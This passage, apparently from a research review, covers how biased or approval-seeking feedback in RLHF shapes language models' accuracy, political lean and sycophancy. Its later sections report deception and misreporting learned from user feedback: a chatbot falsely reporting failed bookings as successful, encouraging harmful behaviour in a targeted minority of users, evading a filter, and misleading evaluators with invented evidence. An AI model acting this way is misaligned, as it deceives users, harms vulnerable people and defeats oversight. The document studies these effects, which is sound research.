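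Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which is why removing inconsistent raters changed so many majority judgements. Part of this link may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing inconsistent raters to improve quality would have favoured the stricter ones.

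Ghafouri and colleagues consider simpler explanations for the raters' inconsistency, including inattention. Against these, they note that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of it, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different people. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

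Their argument is about judgements of harm and value, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. For disputed facts, consistency checks could be counterproductive. A rater who is wrongly certain that crime rose will reject the correct answer every time and pass every check. If raters with firm false beliefs are more consistent than raters who are unsure, filtering for consistency would give the misinformed raters a larger share of the votes.

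*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the concern that a rater's preferences may shift with working conditions. Annotators who screen violent or abusive content for part of the day might later favour replies that offer quick, strong emotional validation. Suppose 45% of rested raters and 60% of strained raters choose a comforting false answer over an accurate one. If half of all ratings come from strained raters, the false answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, even though most rested raters prefer the accurate one.

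Checking whether raters agree would not catch this bias, because strain could bias them all in the same direction. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it but does not measure the effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and little comes from people who rank chatbot answers. Preference datasets rarely record how many hours raters worked or what material they saw earlier, so outsiders would struggle to test the hypothesis on commercial data.

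### A political lean in reward models

A reward model can also favour one political side when the user has expressed no view. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was greater in the larger models, though they also differed in training data and methods.

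Human preference data mixes accuracy with taste, so the researchers next trained reward models on facts alone. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose pretraining text is public. They trained each size separately on four datasets, using pairs of correct and incorrect statements or answers:

- TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that tempt models into falsehoods
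- FEVER, which draws on facts from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which covers scientific knowledge
- a new set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

The lean varied by topic and sometimes reversed. Each number in the table is the overall effect plus that topic's coefficient in the study's regression. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones. The sizes of the numbers can't be compared across the two columns because reward models score on different scales.

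| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained only on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both groups of models preferred right-leaning statements on taxation. Only the models trained on facts did so on the death penalty, which was their clearest reversal of the left-leaning preference. A uniform preference for left-leaning statements would not produce this pattern.

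Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean in the reward models trained on facts. One was that the factual datasets contained political material. The researchers searched by keyword, checked the matches by hand, and found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ questions about climate change. They removed it before training, but the models still showed the lean.

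The other possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to penalize the word. To check, the researchers trained a simple model based only on runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to the Pythia results. Shallow differences in wording are therefore unlikely to be a general explanation, but the simple model would miss subtler differences in style, such as how an argument is structured.

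GPT-3.5 might also have written more convincing political statements for one side, and the researchers warn that generated text can reflect the biases of the model that wrote it. They checked the statements for relevance and quality but did not repeat the test with statements written by people.

They suggest that associations from pretraining may play a part, but did not test this. Pretraining data could include many texts in which careful sourcing and left-leaning positions appear together, so training a model to reward one might also raise its scores for the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence that pretraining can shape a reward model in this way. It compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing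 ever, the models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love".

The difference appeared even when the preference data and training process were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained language models. It generally grew with model size in comparisons between Llama and Gemma chatbots, as the political lean did in the earlier study. So a reward model's values don't come only from its raters. However, Christian and colleagues did not measure left-right lean, so pretraining is only a plausible cause of the political lean.

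Accuracy is another possible cause. If the evidence favours left-leaning claims on some topics and right-leaning claims on others, a reward model that had learned to recognize true statements would lean differently from topic to topic. A high score for a statement that human activity is warming the climate would then reflect accuracy, not political bias. The study could not check this because it sorted statements by topic and political side without separating factual claims from value judgements. Researchers could test it directly with pairs of factual statements in which the true one is sometimes left-leaning and sometimes right-leaning, measuring whether a reward model recognizes unwelcome truths equally well from both sides.

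### Whose opinions score highest

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with survey respondents. One set of comparisons used 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every answer option and converted the scores into percentages, treating them as the shares of a population that chose each option. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched each group's actual answers.

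How closely reward models matched people in general depended mostly on the model, with scores for all respondents ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from PRISM, where 1 is a perfect match. But the seven models were fairly similar in which groups they matched better or worse. On the Pew questions, they best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes relatively poorly.

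This result does not necessarily contradict the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. Both studies tested UltraRM and the OpenAssistant reward model that failed to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but they measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposing statements scores higher, while Elle measured how closely the spread of scores resembles the spread of a group's opinions. A reward model that scores all the options nearly equally will resemble a group whose members are evenly divided, even if it slightly favours the left-leaning option every time. That could explain why groups with extreme views matched poorly, though Elle did not test it. The survey questions have no correct answers, so a poor match with a group does not show that a reward model is wrong or that it would reject facts the group accepts.

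### From a preference to a change in behaviour

These studies don't show that the preferences change a chatbot's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed human preference labels without training a model on them. Fulay and colleagues scored prepared text, as did Elle, and the reward gap between two political statements may differ from the gap among the answers a chatbot would actually give.

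Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. This made the answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake about a poet, even though the same reward model had preferred flattering falsehoods to bare corrections. That kind of error became more common during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model but a different starting model, different prompts and a different optimization method. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

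The data can also mislead in the other direction. Blank and colleagues found that training a model on pairs that favoured correction made it more sycophantic.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures behaviour directly by scoring social sycophancy at every released checkpoint of three training pipelines. This is difficult with pretrained models because they are poor at holding a conversation. Only 15–48% of their replies were both coherent and responsive to the user's situation, compared with over 90% at most later checkpoints.

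## Experiments that train models on biased or approval-seeking feedback

Researchers can test whether a bias in feedback carries over into a chatbot's answers by training copies of one model on different feedback and comparing the results. Some experiments vary who gives the feedback. Others reward a model for pleasing or persuading an audience, then check how its accuracy changed.

### Feedback from opposing parties

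Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback from politically opposite audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The researchers built the feedback from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey questions that includes each party's answers. They trained on the 500 available questions that divided the parties most.

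For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each required to pick one of the survey's options. Each simulated rater was randomly assigned to a party in the 90:10 proportion, and preferred the answer whose option was most popular in that party and rejected the one whose option was least popular. Each audience had fifty simulated raters per question, which produced up to 25,000 comparisons for training one copy of the model with DPO. Both copies started from the same weights and used the same questions and candidate answers.

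This rule makes each party look far more united than it is. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If everyone voted for their own view, an audience of 90% Democrats would choose the supportive answer 58% of the time. Under the experiment's rule, every simulated Democrat chooses that answer and every simulated Republican rejects it, so it wins 90% of the time. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale grows from about 0.3 to 2.2. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test, not an estimate of how much real audiences would make models diverge.

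They then asked both copies 160 new questions that also divided the parties sharply. Averaged over five repetitions, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because even two copies trained on feedback from the same kind of audience would differ a little, and the main experiment had no such pair for comparison. Chance is less likely to explain the direction of the difference, because in all fifteen runs the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that leaned more Democratic on average.

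With half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, the copies diverged on far fewer questions, 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. A lopsided audience can thus have a slight or a large effect depending on how hard the developer trains the model, which fits the role of optimization pressure in the theory.

The researchers also tested whether the effect spread to topics the feedback had not covered. They left out one of four broad areas, such as economic or foreign policy, trained on the other three, and tested only on the omitted area. The two Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions with one prompt format and 33.7% with another, and most of the political difference between them remained. In Mistral, a consistent political difference appeared mainly on economic questions. In GPT-OSS, the direction of the difference changed with the topic and the wording of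 the prompt. The foreign policy results come from only eight questions.

The experiment with Qwen shows only that opinions affect other opinions. If factual answers behaved the same way, a model could become less accurate about crime without any rater having seen a question about crime.

### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to test what happens as feedback accumulates. When they increased the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 20 to 50, divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although the questions and the party balance stayed the same. Each extra rater added another comparison, so the model with 50 raters received about five times as many training updates as the model with 10. Longer training may therefore explain the increase just as well as the larger number of raters.

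They then tested pooled feedback, replacing some of each copy's raters with raters drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of raters drawn from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, but both experiments included a condition with 20 raters per question and fully separate audiences. Divergence in that condition was 26.9% in one experiment and 31.9% in the other. This five-point chance difference is much smaller than the 28-point fall under pooling, but it is almost as large as each step in the accumulation experiment, so the accumulation trend is uncertain. The 3.8% divergence that remained under full pooling also gives a rough idea of how much two copies of this small model differ by chance.

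Pooling feedback makes models more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose raters held the beliefs about crime that Gallup recorded in October 2024 and always chose the answer nearer their own view. A group of 90% Republicans would choose "crime rose" 84% of the time, and a group of 90% Democrats would choose it 35% of the time. Full pooling would end the disagreement between models trained on these two groups, but it would train both towards "crime rose", the false answer that 64% of all adults believed.

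A model can also learn to give each party the answers it likes. In an exploratory experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on balanced feedback in which every prompt named the user's party. Changing the stated party changed Mistral's answer on 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen's on only 3–4%. When copies of each model had learned from separate audiences, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most. Partisan feedback may therefore give one model a general lean and make another sycophantic, though the evidence is weak because each model had only one run. The paper also uses its results in a simulation in which users repeatedly choose among models that learn from them.

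### Ratings from real people

Real groups are less uniform than simulated ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person scored five chatbot replies for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some objectionable material.

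After adjusting for other traits, the researchers found that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Political orientation had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A pool of conservatives would therefore give much more mixed feedback than the simulated Republicans in the previous experiment.

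Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each on ratings from one political or demographic group. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between copies trained on white and Black participants' ratings was almost as large. Copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other quality tested.

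The direction of the political result is surprising at first, because conservatives had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. One possible explanation is that generous raters distinguish less sharply between good and bad replies, so their ratings give the model less to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models, may have rated emotional awareness more as liberals would. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but conservatives might still have rated the models differently.

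The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. At least two people had rated each reply, and they gave different scores about 85% of the time. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity under each method.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per reply | −0.146 |
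| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The last method did badly at least partly because it discarded most of the data. But the amount of data cannot explain the whole pattern, because averaging also leaves one score per reply and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some information about how divided the raters were.

That information would matter for a disputed fact. In the worked example with 70% believers, a majority vote would turn a 59% to 41% split into a clear win for the false answer, hiding how close the vote was. But when most raters are right, majority voting would favour the true answer just as strongly. Ali and colleagues tested these methods only on toxicity, so their results do not show which one produces the most accurate model.

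### The missing experiment on facts

Neither experiment measured factual accuracy. The survey questions were about opinions, and a reply can be polite and emotionally aware but false. No published experiment appears to have trained copies of a model on feedback from groups that disagree about a fact and then tested the copies on that fact. A few studies cover part of this gap.

The closest experiment to training on biased raters' feedback is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, a second set of criteria for each value favoured its opposite. For each set, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using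 an AI judge to grade its replies against the criteria. The judge was a model, but its feedback was still filtered by viewpoint.

The researchers tested the copies on about 3,300 messages containing claims whose validity they had labelled in advance. Copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for copies trained on the opposite criteria. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the average difference grew during training, from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at nearly six points.

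A copy of the model trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so most of the inappropriate agreement did not come from emphasizing these values. The researchers had also searched for values likely to reward agreement. When they drew 20 values at random instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The test mixes factual claims with moral claims, self-assessments and other kinds of claims, so the overall result doesn't show how much agreement with false factual claims increased.

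*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) measures factual errors, but it varies the model's tone rather than the raters. Models trained to sound warmer had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models on ordinary questions. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. Training on ratings from people who favour warmth could therefore reduce accuracy even if those raters have no false beliefs about the subject.

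*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses annotators' tendency to prefer fluent or confident answers even when those answers are wrong. Its method labels answers as factual or not, then reverses comparisons in which a false answer had been preferred to a true one. The paper does not compare raters with different outlooks. Fulay and colleagues instead trained reward models on facts and measured the models' political leanings.

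Researchers could adapt the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues to fill the gap. They would replace the opinion questions with factual ones on which the parties disagree, including truths unwelcome to each side, and check whether each copy's errors match its audience's beliefs. If both copies stay accurate, what the model learned in pretraining has protected it, at least at that training intensity.

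### Competing for an audience

Even when raters don't differ politically, feedback can reduce accuracy if they find inaccurate answers more appealing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, who each compared two messages and chose one.

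El and Zou trained some copies only to imitate the winning messages, and others to predict the audience's comments as well. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the source material. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
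| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also became more common in both models. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. The measure can also count small errors as disinformation. In one of the paper's examples, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

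Disinformation in Llama's social media posts instead fell by 14.7% with one training method and 28.9% with the other, even though the audience preferred the trained copies to the original about 52–53% of the time. The covariance theorem allows for this, because training reduces inaccuracy if a model's inaccurate posts tend to be less popular. The same audience can therefore make one model less accurate and another more accurate, depending on what each wrote before training.

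In the sales experiment, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by about half when it imitated winning pitches, yet its new pitches were hardly more popular than its old ones. If misrepresentation had spread because customers liked it, sales should have improved too. Fine-tuning itself may instead have made the model less careful. The main comparisons can't separate these explanations because they use the model before fine-tuning as the baseline, not a copy trained on randomly chosen messages.

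El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, participants preferred those written by a trained copy of Llama 56.2% of the time, so the simulated customers' tastes evidently overlapped with real people's. This does not show that people preferred the false claims, since the pitches could have improved in other ways.

### Rewarding persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to persuade, using real people's reactions as the reward. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one side. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would move. They then used it to select the highest-scoring of at least 12 draft replies at each turn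 (best-of-N selection).

In Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. An AI system with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

By contrast, fine-tuning the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and did not significantly change persuasion. Accuracy may have risen because some of those conversations came from GPT-4o, which had been through much more extensive post-training than the Llama models that copied it.

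False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but persuasion did not increase. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of persuasion. Selecting persuasive replies added about one claim per conversation, and claims tended to be less accurate in conditions that had more of them. The loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of rewarding replies packed with evidence that few participants could check as they talked.

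This reward also differs from approval. The score is high when a participant who starts out opposed changes their mind, but confirming a view that someone already holds can raise it only a little. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sycophancy. It does show that selecting for a human reaction other than a judgement of accuracy can reduce accuracy somewhat, even with real people and a large model.

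The effect on persuasion was smaller in commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so using the reward model to choose among them made less difference.

### Optimizing for a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied approval more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds, each using simulated users' ratings of the model's latest conversations. The training method, KTO, uses individual examples labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than methods that need pairs of answers.

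In one of their tasks, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot accurately reported the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it ignored the error or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

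Training changed what the chatbot reported, even though the error message with the correct information was always in its input. A model that has learned that raters dislike a crime statistic could behave the same way. One difference is that the simulated customers disliked bad news about their own plans and had no prior belief that the booking had worked.

In another task, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot often agreed with them before training, and afterward it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. The task measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it is further evidence about opinions.

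In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The most unexpected result was that even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The majority's feedback did not protect the minority, because the model could tell the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues point out that such targeting is harder with paid annotators, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

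The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to stop the behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and became more likely to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

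Existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect any change. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Adding safety data sometimes improved its scores without improving its behavior in the therapy task. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

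These results depend on simulated users, most of them played by Llama-3-8B, and the researchers' prompts determined what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues accept that one task, in which users' later ratings depended on whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less if a small share of real users gives such feedback, since a model can single them out. The experiments show that this feedback can teach deception to models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but not how many real users would give it.

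### Convincing but wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. In the main task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes on Chatbot Arena. In a programming task, they rewarded another model for code that passed the two simplest tests.

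They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students to check the results under a time limit, with bonuses for accuracy. Approval of the story answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the specialized reward model and 9.4 points with the general one, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, the evaluators accepted 70% of wrong story answers after training, up from 47% before. Readers reported that the trained model selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers.

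Other researchers later examined the code and found problems that make the story results much less informative. The reward models never received the story, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to work out the correct answer in roughly 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the model could do little except guess and argue convincingly.

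The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, the level expected from guessing. Raising the reward no longer lowered accuracy.

When the critics cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy fell back towards chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have made a difference, in addition to the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or the experiment with the specialized reward model. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they did not rerun the training.

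Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, because real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source. That is true of many raters, and someone comparing two answers about crime may well not open the FBI's tables. But raters' lack of time does not justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, since a chatbot's pretraining data usually includes well-known facts.

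Together, the original experiment and the rerun suggest that the result depends on access to evidence. Training produced persuasive guesses when neither the model nor the reward model could see the relevant passage, and accurate answers when both could. Neither version tested the case most relevant to unwelcome facts, in which the model knows the truth but the raters believe something false.

### From these experiments to deployed chatbots

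Simulated raters let researchers control a bias exactly and repeat the training many times, but the researchers also choose the bias. Williams and colleagues instructed some users to reward harmful replies, and Törnberg and colleagues made every simulated Democrat favour the same option. Their experiments are good evidence that models learn from biased feedback, but weak evidence about how biased real feedback is.

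The experiments that used real people's reactions found modest effects. Models trained on different groups' ratings differed by three to five points in tone, and selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy by about two points. These figures are not directly comparable with the 41% divergence in Qwen's opinions, because they measure different things and the training differed in intensity. The modest effects suggest that real raters' disagreement and inconsistency weaken the signal a model receives.

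Differences in model size and training make the results harder to apply to commercial chatbots. Most of the trained models had between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters. Larger models usually know more facts, which should limit amplification. But companies can train for much longer and on far more feedback than these researchers did, and training intensity mattered a great deal in the political experiment. Nobody outside the companies can say which difference has the greater effect.

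One study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), comes from a deployed chatbot. It describes a reward model trained to predict whether users would mark a reply with a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave that reaction. A company can therefore predict live approval quite accurately and optimize for it. The paper warns that this reward model mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

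## Comparisons of models before and after feedback training

Some developers publish a model's weights from several points in its training, called checkpoints. These usually include the base model before any post-training, a version trained to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and later versions that have also been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers can find the stage at which a model starts to discount true claims by asking every checkpoint the same questions.

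Researchers can also check whether a model that gives a false answer after feedback training still represents the truth. A chatbot that wrongly says crime rose may have lost the correct figure, or it may be withholding it. If it is withholding the figure, a neutral question or an examination of the model's internal activity would still recover it. "Withholding" here means only that the answer differs from what the model represents, and doesn't imply intention.

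### The same claim from a cook and an accountant

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether a model's judgement of a claim depends on the job of the person making it. They presented claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact as social media posts by invented people. In the strictest version of the test, only the job changed, so the same false claim about Connecticut's slot machines could come from a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice president at a logistics company. The model had to answer "True" or "False", and the researchers recorded the probability of each word. The job gap is how much further the model leans towards "False" when the poster has a lower-status job.

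The first comparison covered base and final checkpoints in six model families, using 1,792 claims from posters with randomized profiles. Training also changes how a model responds to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour, so an increase in the job gap counted only if it exceeded this drift. The increase did so in two models, Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 32B, where it was at most 0.8 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively. Both models used the Tülu-3 recipe, whose data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

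Meta's Llama 3.1 70B starts from the same base model as Tülu-3 70B, but Meta's own training did not widen the gap, so the base model alone can't explain the effect. Training by Alibaba and Mistral did not widen the gap beyond drift either. Google's Gemma 3 failed a control test, so its result is unusable.

To find which training stage caused the reversal, the researchers tested OLMo-2 32B at four checkpoints with 400 new claims. The base model leaned about 0.4 points towards "True" for lower-status posters. After supervised fine-tuning, it leaned about 0.4 points towards "False", and the final model leaned about 0.5 points the same way. Most of the reversal therefore happened before preference tuning. In Tülu-3 70B, just over half of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, about a fifth during preference tuning, and the rest in the last stage.

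Measurements inside OLMo-2 showed that the model already represented the poster's job before fine-tuning, and that training changed how this information affected the answer. A simple classifier could read the job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage. When the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal for a lower-status job, the base model moved towards "True" and the trained models towards "False".

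This is evidence that raters don't cause every such bias. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use comparisons between answers, so raters' choices could not have directly caused the reversal at that stage. The fine-tuning examples showed no obvious bias against people in lower-status jobs either. AlDahoul and Zaki found only 57 claims attributed to someone in a named lower-status job in 866,138 conversations, and no source that paired such jobs with doubtful replies. They suspect a diffuse cause but have not retrained the model without particular data to find it. A developer who replaced the raters to fix this gap in a finished chatbot would probably be changing the wrong stage of training.

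The practical effect is tiny. About 2% of paired verdicts changed when the poster's job changed. In the base model, these changes favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points, while in the trained model they were nearly balanced, so training mostly removed a leniency towards lower-status posters in outright verdicts. OLMo-2's gap also appeared only when the job was part of a natural biography, not when it was on a labelled profile card. The test concerns unwelcome speakers rather than unwelcome claims.

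In October 2026, the researchers sent 800 claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the models' responses showed more doubt about claims from lower-status posters than about claims from higher-status ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores favoured lower-status posters by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The companies do not release base versions of these models, so the result can't show whether training removed a bias or never created one.

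Party labels had a larger effect in one model, Tülu-3 70B. On 552 politically neutral claims, training shifted it towards doubting posts from a "Proud Republican" more than posts from a "Proud Democrat", by up to about 2.6 points. Llama 3.1 70B shifted the same way by less than a point, and OLMo-2 shifted the opposite way by about a point. The direction of the party effect varied with the base model, while the job effect varied with the training recipe, which suggests that the two biases have different origins.

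### When models start giving way to users

Studies differ on when in training sycophancy begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested whether three openly documented models agreed with users' opinions, gave flattering personal advice, and abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
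|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across all three tests, the checkpoints trained only on examples already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned ones. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

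The newer study's result for OLMo 3 seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found a sharp rise at the preference stage. In their study, users made short objections to multiple-choice answers. In the newer study, users escalated their objections to arguments and citations, and the model already abandoned most of its answers before preference tuning, which may have left less room for an increase.

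The two studies agree on Tülu 3, where sycophancy fell slightly during preference tuning. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with a strong model writing all the preferred answers and a weak one writing all the rejected answers, sycophancy more than doubled. The choice of models that write the answers therefore matters here, as it did in OLMo 3. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that filtering 30,000 suspect pairs out of OLMo 3's preference data reduced sycophancy only slightly.

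*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim affects it and how strongly it favoured that answer beforehand. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 3 to 1, and its trained version favours it by 100 to 1. If a user's hint makes the wrong answer ten times as likely relative to the right one, the base model switches and the trained one doesn't, although the hint affected both equally.

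Yao and colleagues measured the two quantities separately in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Post-training made the models much firmer, increasing their typical log-odds lead by a factor of two to twenty. After accounting for firmness, they found that two kinds of sycophancy appeared at different stages.

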